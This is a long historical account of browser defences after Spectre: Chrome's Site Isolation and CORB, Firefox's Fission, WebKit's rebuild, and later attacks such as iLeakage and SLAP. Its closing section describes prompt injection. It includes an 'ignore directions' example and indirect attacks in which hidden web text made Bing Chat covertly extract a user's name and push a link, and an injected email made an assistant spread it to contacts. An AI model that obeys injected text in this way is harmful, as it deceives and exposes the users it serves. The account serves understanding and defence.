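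All four companies had shipped at least one measure within five days of the disclosure, and Safari's update of 8 January already included the first compiler changes. It helped that, before the disclosure, Kocher and colleagues had reported their results to processor makers and contacted Apple, Google and Microsoft, among others. The measures were also much smaller jobs than rebuilding a browser, because a company could make a clock less precise or switch off a feature without changing which process a page ran in.

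In January, some engineers still hoped that software could fix Spectre permanently. Apple's long-term plan was to make the attack impossible even for scripts with precise clocks, and Mozilla was experimenting with ways to stop the leak closer to its source. Google's engineers lost that hope within months. In Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (2018), last updated on 29 May, Chrome's security team told colleagues to assume that any active web content could read everything in its process. The team valued the compiler changes mainly as a stopgap until Site Isolation was ready, and expected that it might one day stop trying to keep up with new attacks. In *A year with Spectre* (2019), the V8 team wrote that its research into attacks had advanced much faster than its research into defences. It also thought the effort spent on Spectre was out of proportion to the threat.

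The coarser clocks also slowed other timing attacks. After browsers began to relax them, Rokicki, Maurice and Laperdrix (2021) found in *SoK* that these attacks could leak data faster than two years earlier. Google had allowed more precise clocks in Chrome on desktop computers because Site Isolation was in place there. People using Firefox, Safari or Chrome on Android depended on the stopgaps for longer.

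## 2013 to 2019: how Chrome put each site in its own process

Google had been building Site Isolation since 2013, originally as a defence against ordinary bugs in the renderer process. The work took five years, and most of the difficulty came from pages that contain frames from other sites. On desktop, it increased memory use by about a tenth and slowed Chrome very little. In September 2019 Google released a narrower version for Android phones.

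### The research browsers

Charlie Reis, who later led the project, built a prototype multi-process browser at the University of Washington in 2007. The next year he interned on the Chrome team, where he worked on which pages should share a renderer process. *Isolating Web Programs in Modern Browser Architectures* (Reis and Gribble, 2009) described the outcome and proposed the site as the unit to isolate, mainly to keep a page that crashed or used too much memory from affecting the others.

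Chrome followed Reis and Gribble's scheme only in part. It gave a tab a new process when the user typed an address or chose a bookmark, but usually kept the old process when the user clicked a link. It rendered every frame in the same process as its parent page. Once about 20 renderer processes were running, it reused them for unrelated sites. Reis and Gribble thought this was good enough for reliability. They argued that strict isolation was feasible and left its use for security to future work.

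A group led from Microsoft Research was already trying the strict version, in which every origin gets its own processes, even if it appears only in a frame. *The Multi-Principal OS Construction of the Gazelle Web Browser* (Wang, Grier and colleagues, 2009) describes the group's prototype, which was built from parts of Internet Explorer. A small trusted core controlled all access to the network, the screen and stored data. The group concluded that converting an existing browser to this design was realistic.

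Gazelle put security ahead of compatibility with existing websites. For example, it did not let two subdomains of a site agree to read each other's pages, because a page that agrees to this cannot control which other subdomains gain access. The prototype could browse 19 of the 20 most popular sites, but its rules changed how eight of the top 100 behaved. Researchers could accept that and leave the compatibility problems for later study, but a company with a large share of the world's browser users could hardly do the same.

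OP, a research browser from the University of Illinois, put both pages and parts of the browser itself, such as the JavaScript engine, in separate processes. Wang and colleagues objected that separating the browser's parts slowed down those that have to communicate constantly and made pages no safer from one another. *Trust and Protection in the Illinois Browser Operating System* (Tang, Mai and King, 2010) describes a new operating system, written along with a browser to reduce the amount of code that users had to trust. By 2010, several groups had shown that a browser could keep sites in separate processes, though none of their browsers could handle the whole web.

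### Why the project started in 2013

The first multi-process browsers were fairly easy to make, because each renderer process could run its own copy of an existing rendering engine, the software that turns a web page's code into what appears on screen. Those engines were written to handle a page and all its frames in one process, so drawing a frame in a different process meant changing the engine. Chrome then used WebKit, an engine it shared with Apple's Safari.

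In 2013 Google split off its own version of WebKit, called Blink. Reis said in Chromium's 2023 interview that the split was "absolutely necessary" because his team could not make such large changes to shared code. According to the timeline in his lecture *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre* (2019), the Site Isolation team formed and started work on frames at the time of the split. Reis and colleagues also count five years of development up to the 2018 release, so 2013 is a sound start date.

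The team expected attackers to keep finding bugs in the renderer, however hard Google worked to remove them. Chromium's overview of Site Isolation reports that slightly later, over the five releases from Chrome 69 to 73, engineers learned of 56 potentially exploitable bugs in renderer components, despite years of automated testing, developer training and rewards for outside researchers. Anyone who exploited such a bug could reach other sites' data in the same process.

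### Locking a process to one site

The more trusted part of Chrome, called the browser process, handles the network, stored data and the windows on screen. Under Site Isolation, it also works out each page's site from its address, picks a renderer process for the page and locks that process to the site.

When the reader clicks a link from the news site to her bank, Chrome therefore has to change processes during the navigation. It has to keep the old process running after the click because the news page may first need to show a prompt checking whether she wants to leave with a half-written comment. The link may also turn out to be a file download, in which case the news page should stay open. The browser process waits to switch until the network response shows that a new page is coming. If the server redirects the request to a third site, the browser process may have to choose a different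 process again.

A step in a tab's history can include frames from several sites, and each frame may contain a partly completed form. When the user clicks the back button, the browser process sends each renderer process only the saved data for its own site.

### Drawing frames in separate processes

Frames were by far the largest part of the work. Suppose the news page contains an advert from another site. The browser process now assigns the page and the advert to different renderer processes, but scripts on the page must still be able to find the advert's frame and interact with it in a few permitted ways, such as sending it a message.

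To make this possible, each process keeps a map of all the frames on the page. If a frame's contents are in another process, the map has a proxy, a stand-in object that holds only what other sites may use under the web's rules. A script on the news page can look up the advert's frame by name and immediately find the proxy. If the script sends a message, its process passes the message to the browser process, which delivers it to the real frame. Reis thought the team had been lucky that web standards already allowed such messages to arrive after a delay. When a frame's name changes, the browser process updates every proxy for it, but never copies anything sensitive, such as a full web address.

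Each renderer process also draws its own frames, and a separate process combines them on screen. This prevents the advert's process from reading what the news page displays. To send a mouse click to the right renderer process, the browser process has to determine which frame was under the pointer. This can be difficult when a page rotates a frame or makes it transparent. The browser process then queries the parent frame's process about that point, which is slower.

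Many features had relied on one process having access to the whole page. To search a page for a word, for instance, Chrome used to check each frame in turn. Now the browser process has to collect results from several renderer processes, handle a crash in any of them, and prevent one site from finding out whether the word appears in another site's frame. Reis and colleagues list more than 30 features that needed similar changes, including printing, spellchecking, zoom, drag and drop, and screen reader support.

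### Checks in the browser process

Separate processes are enough protection against a Spectre attack, which can only read memory. An attacker who has taken over a renderer process through a bug can also send false requests to the browser process. In older parts of Chrome, such an attacker could name any origin in a request, and the browser process would return that origin's cookies.

With Site Isolation, the browser process locks each renderer process to one site and checks the renderer's requests against that site. A renderer locked to the advert's site cannot get the bank's cookies, saved passwords or permission to use the camera. An uncompromised renderer would never request them, so the browser process can treat such a request as a sign of an attack and shut the renderer down.

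Most of these checks came after the main release. The version that reached users in 2018 was designed to stop Spectre, which was then a new threat. Chromium's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) announced that desktop Chrome 77 also defended against fully compromised renderers. That had been the project's original goal, and it came about sixteen months after the Spectre defence.

### Cross-Origin Read Blocking

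A hostile page could still bring another site's data into its own process by requesting it. Web pages may include images and scripts from any site, so the attacker's page can request the bank's account page as if it were an image. The browser sends the reader's login cookie with the request, and the bank returns her account details. No image appears because the reply is a web page, but without a further defence her details would be in the attacker's process, where a Spectre attack could read them.

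Chrome's answer was Cross-Origin Read Blocking (CORB), which checks replies before they enter a renderer process. It looks for three formats that often carry private data: HTML, which web pages are written in, and JSON and XML, which sites use to send data. None of these works as an image or a script, except one XML-based image format, which CORB lets through. When CORB finds one of the three formats in a reply from another site, it passes on an empty reply unless that site has given the page permission to read the data.

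Servers often mislabel files. Many JavaScript libraries are labeled as HTML, and pages that depend on them would break if Chrome relied on the label. Gazelle had sorted files by their labels alone. According to Chromium's *Cross-Origin Read Blocking (CORB)*, doing that in Chrome would have blocked almost 20% of the replies that CORB checks.

CORB therefore reads the start of the file as well, and usually blocks it only if the contents match the label. For example, CORB blocks a file labelled as HTML if it begins with the standard opening of a web page, but lets it through if it begins with JavaScript. Both HTML and JavaScript can start with an HTML comment, so CORB skips the comment and looks at what follows. Two of the research browsers, OP2 and IBOS, would have blocked legitimate scripts that start with such a comment.

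With these checks, an early test version of Chrome blocked 0.961% of replies in February 2018. More than half of those were already empty, and many of the rest were replies to invisible images that sites use only to count visits. Based on Chromium's figures, a page could probably have noticed the blocking for at most about 0.13% of replies.

To preserve this compatibility, CORB lets a file through when it cannot determine whether to block it. If a bank sends account data with the wrong label, the data may still end up in an attacker's process. A site can add a header (a line of information sent with the file) that makes browsers trust its labels instead of guessing, but that leaves part of the protection to website developers. Chromium has since developed a successor, Opaque Response Blocking, which Chromium's *Cross-Origin Read Blocking / Opaque Resource Blocking (CORB/ORB)* describes as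 a second version of the same solution.

### Five years of work and a staged release

Reis and colleagues report that the whole effort took about 4,000 code changes by around 350 contributors, who added or altered some 450,000 lines in 9,000 files. Reis put Chrome at more than five million lines of C++. The 20 most active people made 72% of the changes, but they needed help from people all over the project because so many features depended on the old design.

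The team released the new design in stages to limit how much could break at once. It began with extensions, add-ons that have more privileges than web pages. From Chrome 56, a web page framed inside an extension ran in its own process. This affected only about 1% of page loads, but it was the first real use of the frame code.

In December 2017, Chrome 63 let companies isolate sites of their choice and let individual users turn on isolation for all sites. The feature still had known faults, and Reis recalled in Chromium's interview that it suited people who cared more about Spectre than about whether printing worked. Companies that tried it reported at least 24 problems.

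Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, found the Spectre processor flaw in June 2017, and companies prepared their defences in secret for about six months. Reis's team was planning to isolate a limited set of sites when it heard about Spectre. It changed its schedule and spent roughly six months getting printing, developer tools, extensions and other features to work with full isolation.

Reis links the December 2017 option to Spectre, so his team had probably heard about the flaw before the public did in January. Chrome's lag is usually measured from the public disclosure, which leaves out some of Google's preparation time. Chrome 67 was released in May 2018, about eleven months after Horn discovered the flaw. A team starting from nothing could not have finished even in eleven months.

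Google turned the feature on for a growing share of users while watching for crashes and slowdowns. When it announced the release on 11 July 2018, Google still kept 1% of desktop users on the old design for comparison. Users and developers reported about 20 bugs in the new code, none serious enough to make the team turn it off.

A few websites had to change. If a page resized a frame and then sent it a message, the message could now reach the frame before the new size did. The HTML standard had never required the old order, so Google did not try to preserve it and instead told developers how to fix their pages.

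### What it cost users

Reis and colleagues measured the overhead of Site Isolation on Windows computers running Chrome 69 for two weeks from 1 October 2018. They compared equal-sized groups of users with and without it, drawn from people whose browsers sent usage statistics to Google. Google was testing its own product, but this comparison is much better evidence than a laboratory test because it includes the mix of tabs and sites that people actually use.

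In the table, a quarter of measurements fall below the 25th percentile, so for loading times it represents a fast page. The 99th percentile represents the heaviest use or the slowest pages.

| Measure | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 | +50.6% |
| Memory per renderer process, median | 87.2 MB | 42.3 MB | −51.5% |
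| Total memory, 25th percentile | 353 MB | 398 MB | +12.6% |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | +8.6% |
| Time until a page's first content appears, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms | +2.25% |
| Same, after pressing back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms | +28.3% |
| Same, after pressing back or forward, 99th percentile | 4,637 ms | 4,952 ms | +6.8% |
| Share of navigations that change process | 5.73% | 56.0% | Almost ten times as many |

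The number of processes grew much faster than total memory, because the same pages were now spread over more and smaller processes. Page loads slowed by 2.25% at most. Going back or forward took 28.3% longer, though that is only a twentieth of a second. The increase was larger there because Chrome often has those pages stored already, so it can't start a process while waiting for the network. The 99th-percentile delay for mouse scrolling also rose by 8.6%.

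Several optimisations kept these figures down:

- **Sharing processes within a site.** When a page contains a frame from a site that is already open in another tab, Chrome puts the frame in that site's existing process. Whole tabs from the same site start to share only when the computer is running many processes. Without any sharing, the heaviest users could have had about 80 renderer processes instead of 53.
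- **Starting early.** Chrome starts the new process while it waits for the website to reply, and lets the old page finish its closing tasks in the background.
- **Keeping a spare.** Chrome keeps one unused renderer process ready for whichever site comes next. Without it, first content would have appeared 5.1% later at the 25th percentile instead of 2.25%, and 40.7% later after pressing back or forward. Chrome does without the spare when memory is short.
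- **Isolating less.** Chrome separates sites instead of origins and leaves images in the process of the page that displays them.

Sharing processes saves the most memory when people have several tabs open, so tests of single pages gave worse results. When the team loaded a gaming site that needed ten processes, with nothing else open in the browser, memory use rose by 89%. Someone who saw only such tests might have decided the design used too much memory to ship.

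Some demanding web applications may have run faster overall, because desktop Chrome could remove the compiler measures added in early 2018 and let developers use shared memory again.

### What it stopped and what it missed

Putting each site in its own process limits the damage from bugs like the 94 same-origin-policy bypasses of 2014 to 2018. An attacker can't use such a bug to read another site's document when that document is in a different process, but the bug can still expose another origin on the same site.

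Reports of new bypasses fell from nine in the six months before the desktop release to two in the six months after it, and Site Isolation blocked both. The numbers are small and depend on what researchers chose to look for and report, but they fit what the design should achieve.

Researchers also began looking for ways around the new barriers. In December 2019, Oskov and Reis described a bug in how Chrome handled the temporary addresses that a page can create for data in its memory. Each address includes the page's origin. A compromised renderer could give a false origin and get Chrome to load the attacker's code into the victim site's process. The person who reported the bug received $8,000. The fix made the browser process check whether the renderer had access to that origin's data. Another bug let a compromised renderer read or delete databases that other sites had stored in the browser,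 because the code accepted whatever origin the renderer gave without checking it. These were ordinary mistakes that engineers could patch one at a time, and an attacker usually needed a separate renderer bug to exploit them.

Other weaknesses came from the design itself. Images, videos, scripts and style sheets from other sites still enter a page's process, because pages need to use them. The team looked at moving images out of that process and found it would add a lot of complexity. Reis and colleagues counted 14 bugs that let attackers steal images or media from other sites. A website can protect a private image by refusing to send it to other sites' pages, but it has to set this up itself.

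Different origins on one site can also share a process, which matters when a company hosts less trustworthy material on a subdomain. Chrome's engineers would have preferred to separate every origin, as Gazelle did, but compatibility ruled that out.

Finally, some attacks work across processes. Five of the reported bugs let an attacker learn something about a page in another process from timing, such as when a frame finishes loading. In 2019 researchers published new processor attacks that could leak data from one process to another. Site Isolation cannot stop these, and Reis and colleagues argued that operating systems and processor makers have to protect the boundary between processes.

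### The smaller version for Android

Putting each site in its own process was harder on phones because they have less memory. Phone users also typically have one active tab, and Android often shuts down background processes to free memory. A new frame therefore has fewer existing processes to share, so the optimisation that helped most on desktop computers saves less memory on phones.

In September 2019, Chrome 77 for Android therefore isolated only sites where people log in with a password. After a user enters a password on a site, Chrome gives that site its own process on later visits. Other sites can still share processes. Chrome stores the list of protected sites on the phone and deletes it when the user clears the browsing history. Chromium also supplied a list of sites where mobile users most often enter passwords, so that new users would have some protection from the start.

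This version used about 3 to 5% more memory. Google turned it on for 99% of users whose phones met the 2 GB minimum. People with a suitable phone could choose to isolate every site, which used more memory.

The Android version was weaker in other ways. It protected against Spectre, but the checks against a compromised renderer were not ready, because they are more complicated when some processes can hold several sites. It also had to guess which sites to isolate. A user who logged in through another company's account might never type a password on the site itself, and Chrome did not start isolating such sites until version 92, in July 2021.

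The memory limit has lasted much longer. In August 2026, Chromium's overview still listed phones with less than 2 GB of memory as unsupported, along with WebView, the component Android apps use to show web pages.

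## 2018 to 2026: Firefox, Safari and phones

Mozilla and Apple had no head start like Google's. Mozilla's engineers were changing Firefox's code by April 2018, but Site Isolation didn't reach desktop users until November 2021 or Android users until January 2026. Apple gave Safari a weaker form of process separation in 2018, and its engineers were still getting basic features to work with full separation in spring 2026. Meanwhile, researchers published new Spectre-type attacks that could read other sites' data in Safari.

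### Firefox on the desktop

Mozilla calls its version Project Fission. An early schedule on Mozilla's project page listed a basic framework for running frames in separate processes by 28 February 2019, and partly working frames by 6 May. The team aimed to pass 90% of a large set of automated browser tests by 12 November. It planned for Mozilla's own staff to use Fission by the middle of 2020, and for some users of Nightly and Beta, Firefox's two test versions, to have it before the end of that year. It set no date for the public release.

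In spring 2021 Mozilla was still testing Fission on a subset of Nightly and Beta users. The release rollout began that November, two years after the target date for passing 90% of the tests. If the team met that target, getting from there to the release rollout took longer than reaching 90%.

The project page listed known faults that remained. Frames from other sites came out blank in printed pages and screenshots, and Firefox did not record their history. When Firefox reopened an earlier session, it sometimes lost the zoom level, scroll position or form contents. Some extensions did not fully work, and the video players on YouTube and Twitch had problems. People with many tabs open could run out of memory or file descriptors, the handles that an operating system gives a program for its open files and connections.

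Several of these faults came from the problem Google had in Chrome. Firefox's older code kept a page and its frames in one tree of objects, and features such as printing relied on finding every frame there. Mozilla's engineers had to find such code and rewrite it to use a new kind of object that does much the same job as Chrome's proxies.

Mozilla took 43 months from April 2018 to reach desktop users, less than the five years Google took. Mozilla probably benefited from coming second. Its engineers could study a working design, and website owners had already had three years to repair the sites that Chrome's change broke.

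Like Chrome's version, Fission limits the damage from ordinary bugs. In Mozilla's example, an attacker who takes over a blog's process should no longer be able to use the Facebook button on the page to post messages as the reader. Mozilla's engineers also expected some everyday benefits, since a frame that crashes or does heavy computation no longer affects pages from other sites.

Mozilla turned Fission on in two steps. On 9 November 2021 it began changing a setting remotely for users of Firefox 94 and 95, and it recorded this rollout as ending on 10 May 2022. The second step made Fission the built-in default in Firefox 97, in February 2022, one version later than the Mozilla engineer cpeterson had first planned in *Enable Fission pref by default in Firefox 97*. Mozilla did not make the same change in Firefox 91 ESR, its slower-moving version for organisations. Engineers later linked about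 twenty bugs to the new default, including nine that were still open years afterwards.

### Firefox on phones

The change in Firefox 97 did not cover Android. Mozilla's early schedule put the Android version second, with work starting in about 2021. That version reached users in Firefox 147 on 13 January 2026. If the work did start in 2021, it took about as long as Chrome's original project, even though much of the engine was already finished.

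Mozilla's release notes gave no reason for the delay. The most likely reason is memory, because Fission initially used too much of it on desktop computers and phones have less to spare. Google had also run into this limit. In July 2019, two months before Google released site isolation in Chrome for Android, *Turn on default SiteInstance by default* (Colwell, 2019) changed Chrome so that Android sites that did not need isolation would use fewer processes.

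In 2019 Google gave most Chrome users on Android partial protection, covering the sites where they typed passwords. Mozilla described its 2026 Android release as using "the same Site Isolation safeguards already in use by desktop Firefox", and mentioned no restriction to login sites and no minimum amount of memory. Firefox's Android users waited more than six years longer than Chrome's, but apparently got a more complete defence.

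### Safari's partial measure of 2018

Apple's first step after the emergency measures of January 2018 was to give a tab a new process whenever the user moved to a different site. In June 2018 this was not yet on by default on Apple's systems. Dumez (2018), in *Enable process swap on navigation to new origin*, explained that some of WebKit's tests were failing and that performance would need work afterwards, since a new process takes time to launch and starts without the old one's cached data. By November it was on by default on Macs, according to WebKit's *Changeset 238137*.

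This protected people who went from one site to another in the same tab. If a reader left a news page for her bank, the bank's page no longer loaded into the process that had run the news site's code. But an advert in a frame on the news page still shared that page's process, and some pages opened in a new window still shared the process of the site that opened them. The change did not require the browser to draw frames separately, which had taken most of the work on Chrome and Firefox.

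### Rebuilding WebKit

In March 2023, five years after Spectre, Apple engineer Alex Christensen told WebKit's developer mailing list that the full version, Site Isolation, was "beginning to work in the simplest of cases" and had a long way to go. Some of the code for drawing frames differs between operating systems, so he asked for volunteers to write the missing parts for WebKit's Windows and Linux versions. One developer offered to do the Windows version and submitted some initial code. In July 2025 Christensen wrote that he had seen no progress outside Apple's platforms.

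Apple has not published a start date for its Site Isolation project, so the project's length cannot be compared fairly with Chrome's five years or Firefox's 43 months. Christensen's message shows that the work had begun by early 2023. Wilander (2025) created the main public entry, *Process isolation for cross-site frames (Site Isolation)*, on 5 February 2025, and said that Apple had been tracking the work internally "for quite some time". Because the work was architectural, he did not file it as a security bug.

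In July 2025 Apple's engineers added basic support for putting frames from different sites in one "slush bucket" process to improve performance (Niwa, 2025, *Add the most basic support for sharing a web process across sites*). A news page with adverts from eight companies might then need two processes instead of nine. The adverts could not read the news page's memory, but a hostile advert might be able to read the memory of another frame in the shared process. This matters little if that frame is another advert, but much more if it is a payment form. The protection this gives will depend on which sites Apple allows into the shared process.

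By the spring of 2026, the work looked like preparation for a release. In March, *Add ews bots for site isolation* (Jenner, 2026) set up automated checks to run all of WebKit's tests with Site Isolation on, so that engineers would notice if a change broke it. But some basic features still didn't work. In April, people who tried Site Isolation on an iPhone or iPad could not type into a frame from another site. The keyboard appeared, but pressing the keys did nothing. In *Make typing work on iOS*, Mittal (2026) called this a major obstacle to everyday use.

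The fault illustrates why this kind of rebuilding is slow. iOS inserts text into a page only if WebKit reports that the selected element accepts it. WebKit keeps that information in a numbered record and replaces the record only when an update with a higher number arrives, so a late message can't overwrite a newer one.

Suppose a reader is scrolling through a news page, and the record is at update 10, which lists the page as not accepting text. She taps a comment box in a frame from another site. Without isolation, the page and the frame share a process, which sends update 11 to report that text is now accepted, and her keys work. With isolation, the frame has its own process, which numbers its first update 1. WebKit compared 1 with 10, discarded the new update as out of date, and kept reporting that the page did not accept text.

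Mittal fixed this by keeping a separate record for each process and consulting the one for the frame the user had selected. Typing still failed because WebKit sent the text to the main page's process, so he changed that too. The original code made sense when a page had only one process. Nobody could have found the fault by looking for security bugs, and many other browser features also assume that a page has only one process.

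Apple's engineers also had to rebuild the back/forward cache, which keeps the page a user has just left in memory so that the back button can restore it at once. When a page's frames are in several processes, the browser has to suspend and resume them all together. Firefox's list of faults had included the same problem. Engineers had to switch on the new cache and Site Isolation separately until 3 June 2026, when *Enable MultiProcessBackForwardCache automatically when Site Isolation is active* (Suzuki, 2026) made Site Isolation turn on the new cache automatically.

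### Whether Safari 27 has it

Site Isolation was still off by default in WebKit in early June 2026. In *Update all bots to use --site-isolation-enabled-by-default* (2026), Jenner proposed that all of WebKit's test machines use the new setting that imitates having it on. The setting also let engineers ignore harmless differences, such as test results arriving in a different order when frames have their own processes. Engineers usually do such work shortly before changing a default, so Safari 27, due that autumn, was the obvious candidate for turning it on.

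It is unclear from public sources whether Apple made the change. WebKit (2026) announced Safari 27.0 on 17 September with 83 features and 844 fixes, but the announcement's table of contents has no heading for security or Site Isolation. Releasebot's *Safari Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which shortens Apple's notes, does not list the change under Safari 27 or any later version up to the 27.3 beta of 3 November. Apple would have had good reason to publicise a defence it had spent years building, so the omission suggests that the feature was still off. This is weak evidence, though, because shortened notes leave things out and a company can turn a feature on remotely, as Mozilla did.

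### Attacks on what remained shared

Researchers kept testing what a Spectre attack could still reach. In September 2021 Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues published *Spook.js*, an attack on Chrome that worked despite Site Isolation because Chrome groups pages by site and not by origin. On a service that gives each user a subdomain, a hostile user's page could share a process with the service's own login page and read a password that the browser had filled in there. A malicious extension, if someone installed it, could also read data from other extensions, because Chrome sometimes put several in one process. Google gave each extension its own process in Chrome 92 but kept grouping ordinary pages by site, for compatibility with older websites.

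In October 2023 *iLeakage*, by Kim, van Schaik and colleagues, described an attack on Safari on Macs, iPhones and iPads that could read data from pages on other domains. The attack needed no timer, so the coarse clocks that Apple had introduced in 2018 did not stop it. Safari was supposed to run each page in a separate process, but according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Apple's Safari browser is still vulnerable to Spectre attacks*, the researchers found a way to open a second page in the attacker's process. In demonstrations, they recovered an Instagram password that a password manager had filled in, subject lines from a Gmail inbox and a list of videos watched on YouTube.

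The Hacker News' *iLeakage* (2023) pointed out that installing Chrome or Firefox on an iPhone did not avoid the problem. Apple required every browser on iPhones and iPads to use WebKit, so these browsers had the same weakness as Safari, whatever Google and Mozilla had built for other systems.

The researchers had told Apple about iLeakage on 12 September 2022, more than 400 days before they published it. By publication, Apple had produced only a mitigation for Macs, which was off by default and which the researchers considered unstable, according to SecurityWeek's *iLeakage attack exploits Safari to steal sensitive data from Macs, iPhones*. The mitigation made Safari switch processes when one site opened another in a new window. To turn it on, users had to type a command to reveal a hidden debugging menu, then find the right item in a list of internal features, according to AppleInsider's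 *iLeakage attack resurrects Spectre with password and website data extraction*. Apple said the research had advanced its understanding of such threats, and it planned to do more in its next scheduled software release.

Two more attacks, SLAP and FLOP, became public in late January 2025. They exploit predictors that Apple had added to newer processors. The original Spectre attack makes a processor guess wrongly about which instructions come next, whereas SLAP and FLOP make it guess wrongly about data. SLAP exploits a predictor, present since the M2 and A15 chips, that guesses which memory address a program will read next. FLOP exploits one that guesses the value a read will return. If that guess is wrong, the processor can work ahead with false data and skip checks that protect memory, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities discovered in Apple processors*. The university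 reported that FLOP made attacks possible in both Safari and Chrome, and could expose credit card details, search histories and calendar events.

In *SLAP*, Kim, Genkin and Yarom stressed the importance of Site Isolation. Open Web Advocacy's *SLAP and FLOP* quotes them as saying that Chrome and Firefox already had it, while Apple's version was "not currently on production releases of Safari". The group campaigns against Apple's browser rules, but WebKit's own records agree with the researchers' statement about Safari.

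The researchers had disclosed SLAP to Apple on 24 May 2024 and FLOP on 3 September 2024. Apple had patched neither when the researchers published the attacks, but planned to fix both in a security update. MacTech's *There are two new speculative execution attacks that impact recent Apple chips* (2025) quotes the company's reply: "we do not believe this issue poses an immediate risk to our users."

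Nobody has reported a criminal using any of these attacks. The SLAP and FLOP researchers wrote on predictors.fail that they had no evidence of real use. TechTarget reported the same of iLeakage, which its discoverers described as very difficult to carry out from start to finish. The Eclectic Light Company's *Speed or security?* (2025) suggests one reason. Each attack works only on certain processors, so a criminal targeting many people would have to identify each visitor's chip and prepare separate code for it. The attacker also has to find something valuable in memory.

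This evidence supports Apple's view that the risk was not immediate. It doesn't rule out past attacks, because SLAP and FLOP leave no traces in logs, and a government or company attacking a few chosen people would not need code that works on every machine. But for most users, the years without Site Isolation in Safari do not seem to have caused any known harm, so Apple had less outside pressure to hurry than the severity of the demonstrations might suggest.

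### Headers that let a site ask for isolation

Browser makers also created a way for individual websites to get stronger isolation without waiting. The main reason was SharedArrayBuffer, a shared-memory feature they had switched off in January 2018 because it can serve as a precise clock. Such a clock is much less dangerous if the page using it has no one else's data in its process. A site can arrange this by sending two headers with its pages.

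The first, Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy, cuts the connection between a page and any windows from other origins that opened it or that it opens. Normally these windows can find and message each other, which is one reason for a browser to keep them in the same process. Without that connection, the browser can move the page to a different process.

The second header, Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy, covers the files a page loads. Its standard setting makes the browser refuse any image, script or frame from another origin unless the owner has agreed to its inclusion, usually by sending a header with the file. If a bank has not agreed, its files will not enter the page's process this way. When a page sends both headers with the strictest settings, the browser treats it as isolated and restores its access to SharedArrayBuffer.

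Firefox restored the feature on these terms in July 2020, and Safari followed in December 2021. Desktop Chrome had restored it for all sites in 2018, relying on Site Isolation, but began requiring the headers in July 2021. By then Chrome's engineers wanted to protect files that Site Isolation leaves in a page's process, such as images from other sites.

Only a small minority of websites send both headers. They suit an application like a video editor, whose developers control nearly everything on the page and need shared memory. A news site has little to gain and would have to get every advertising company, video host and font supplier it uses to cooperate. The first header can also break login and payment windows that need to report back to the page that opened them. The headers strongly protect the sites that send them, but they do little for a user whose bank doesn't.

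A third header, Origin-Agent-Cluster, addresses the weakness that Spook.js exploited. Sending it turns off the old feature that lets a site's subdomains read each other's pages, and Chrome can then put each origin in its own process. According to Releasebot, Apple added support for the header in the Safari 27.3 beta of November 2026. In its release note, Apple says only that the header turns off the old feature, and does not promise a separate process.

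### Lags from January 2018

The table counts months from the disclosure of Spectre to the first default-on release. Chrome's desktop figure runs to July 2018, when The Register's *Google's ghost busters* (2018) reported that Chrome 67 had Site Isolation on for Windows, Mac, Linux and Chrome OS. That figure is low largely because of the five years of work before it. Safari's figure is a minimum, since Site Isolation was still off in early June 2026 and may still be off.

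| Browser | First default-on release | Months from January 2018 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, desktop | July 2018 | 6 | All sites |
| Chrome, Android | September 2019 | 20 | Partial: sites where the user enters a password, on phones with at least 2 GB of memory |
| Firefox, desktop | November 2021 | 46 | All sites |
| Firefox, Android | January 2026 | 96 | Apparently the same as on desktop |
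| Safari, Mac and iPhone | Not confirmed by December 2026 | At least 101 | New process when a tab changes site, on Macs since November 2018; frames from other sites not isolated by default in June 2026 |

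## 2022 to 2025: prompt injection is named, and models are trained to resist it

In September 2022, people using the language model GPT-3 noticed that text they gave it to process could change its task. This weakness became known as prompt injection. A year later, chatbots with the same weakness could read users' email and files. Developers tried marking untrusted text, training models to rank instructions by their source, and running separate detectors for injected instructions. Most of these defences stopped nearly every attack their designers tested, but in October 2025 researchers bypassed all 12 defences they examined.

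### A name for the problem

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English to French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore his directions and output "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did so. He then warned GPT-3 in his request that the text might contain such tricks, but the result was the same.

Simon Willison (2022), a software developer, named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Companies were building products by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into a single string. Willison hoped for a remedy like the one for SQL injection, with one input for instructions and another for data. One of OpenAI's models already had two such inputs, but it still followed instructions placed in the data input. By April 2023 he thought a reliable version would be extremely difficult to build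 with existing models, if it was possible at all.

Goodside suggested an early workaround, putting the untrusted text in quotation marks within a fixed format, but another user soon found a way past it. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. A day later, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!"

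### The first assistants with access to email

In those early cases the attacker was usually the person typing, so the main victim was the company that ran the bot, whereas indirect injection made the user the victim. Greshake and colleagues first demonstrated it on mock assistants they had built, because products with the necessary abilities did not exist yet. They repeated many of the attacks on Bing Chat once they had access to it, as co-author Sahar Abdelnabi explained in The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 4.8.23* (2023). Willison (2023) was already discussing the Bing Chat demonstration on 1 March.

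In one test, a researcher posed as a journalist and asked Bing Chat about the weather. The chatbot had hidden instructions to find out the user's name without raising suspicion. It asked about his work, then whether he wrote under his real name, and later urged him to follow a link. The instructions had not specified any of these tactics. Bing Chat would end a conversation if a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it accepted the same prompts from a web page. In a mock email program, an injected message caused the assistant to send copies of that message to the user's contacts. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, were much less effective in large projects.

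OpenAI began giving ChatGPT access to outside services in March 2023. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* describes add-ons from companies such as Slack and Zapier, and one that let organisations connect their own files and emails. The company's testers had already found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent emails. As a precaution, OpenAI let its own browsing plugin fetch pages but not submit forms. Willison, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity*, said that tools like these turned prompt injection "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability".

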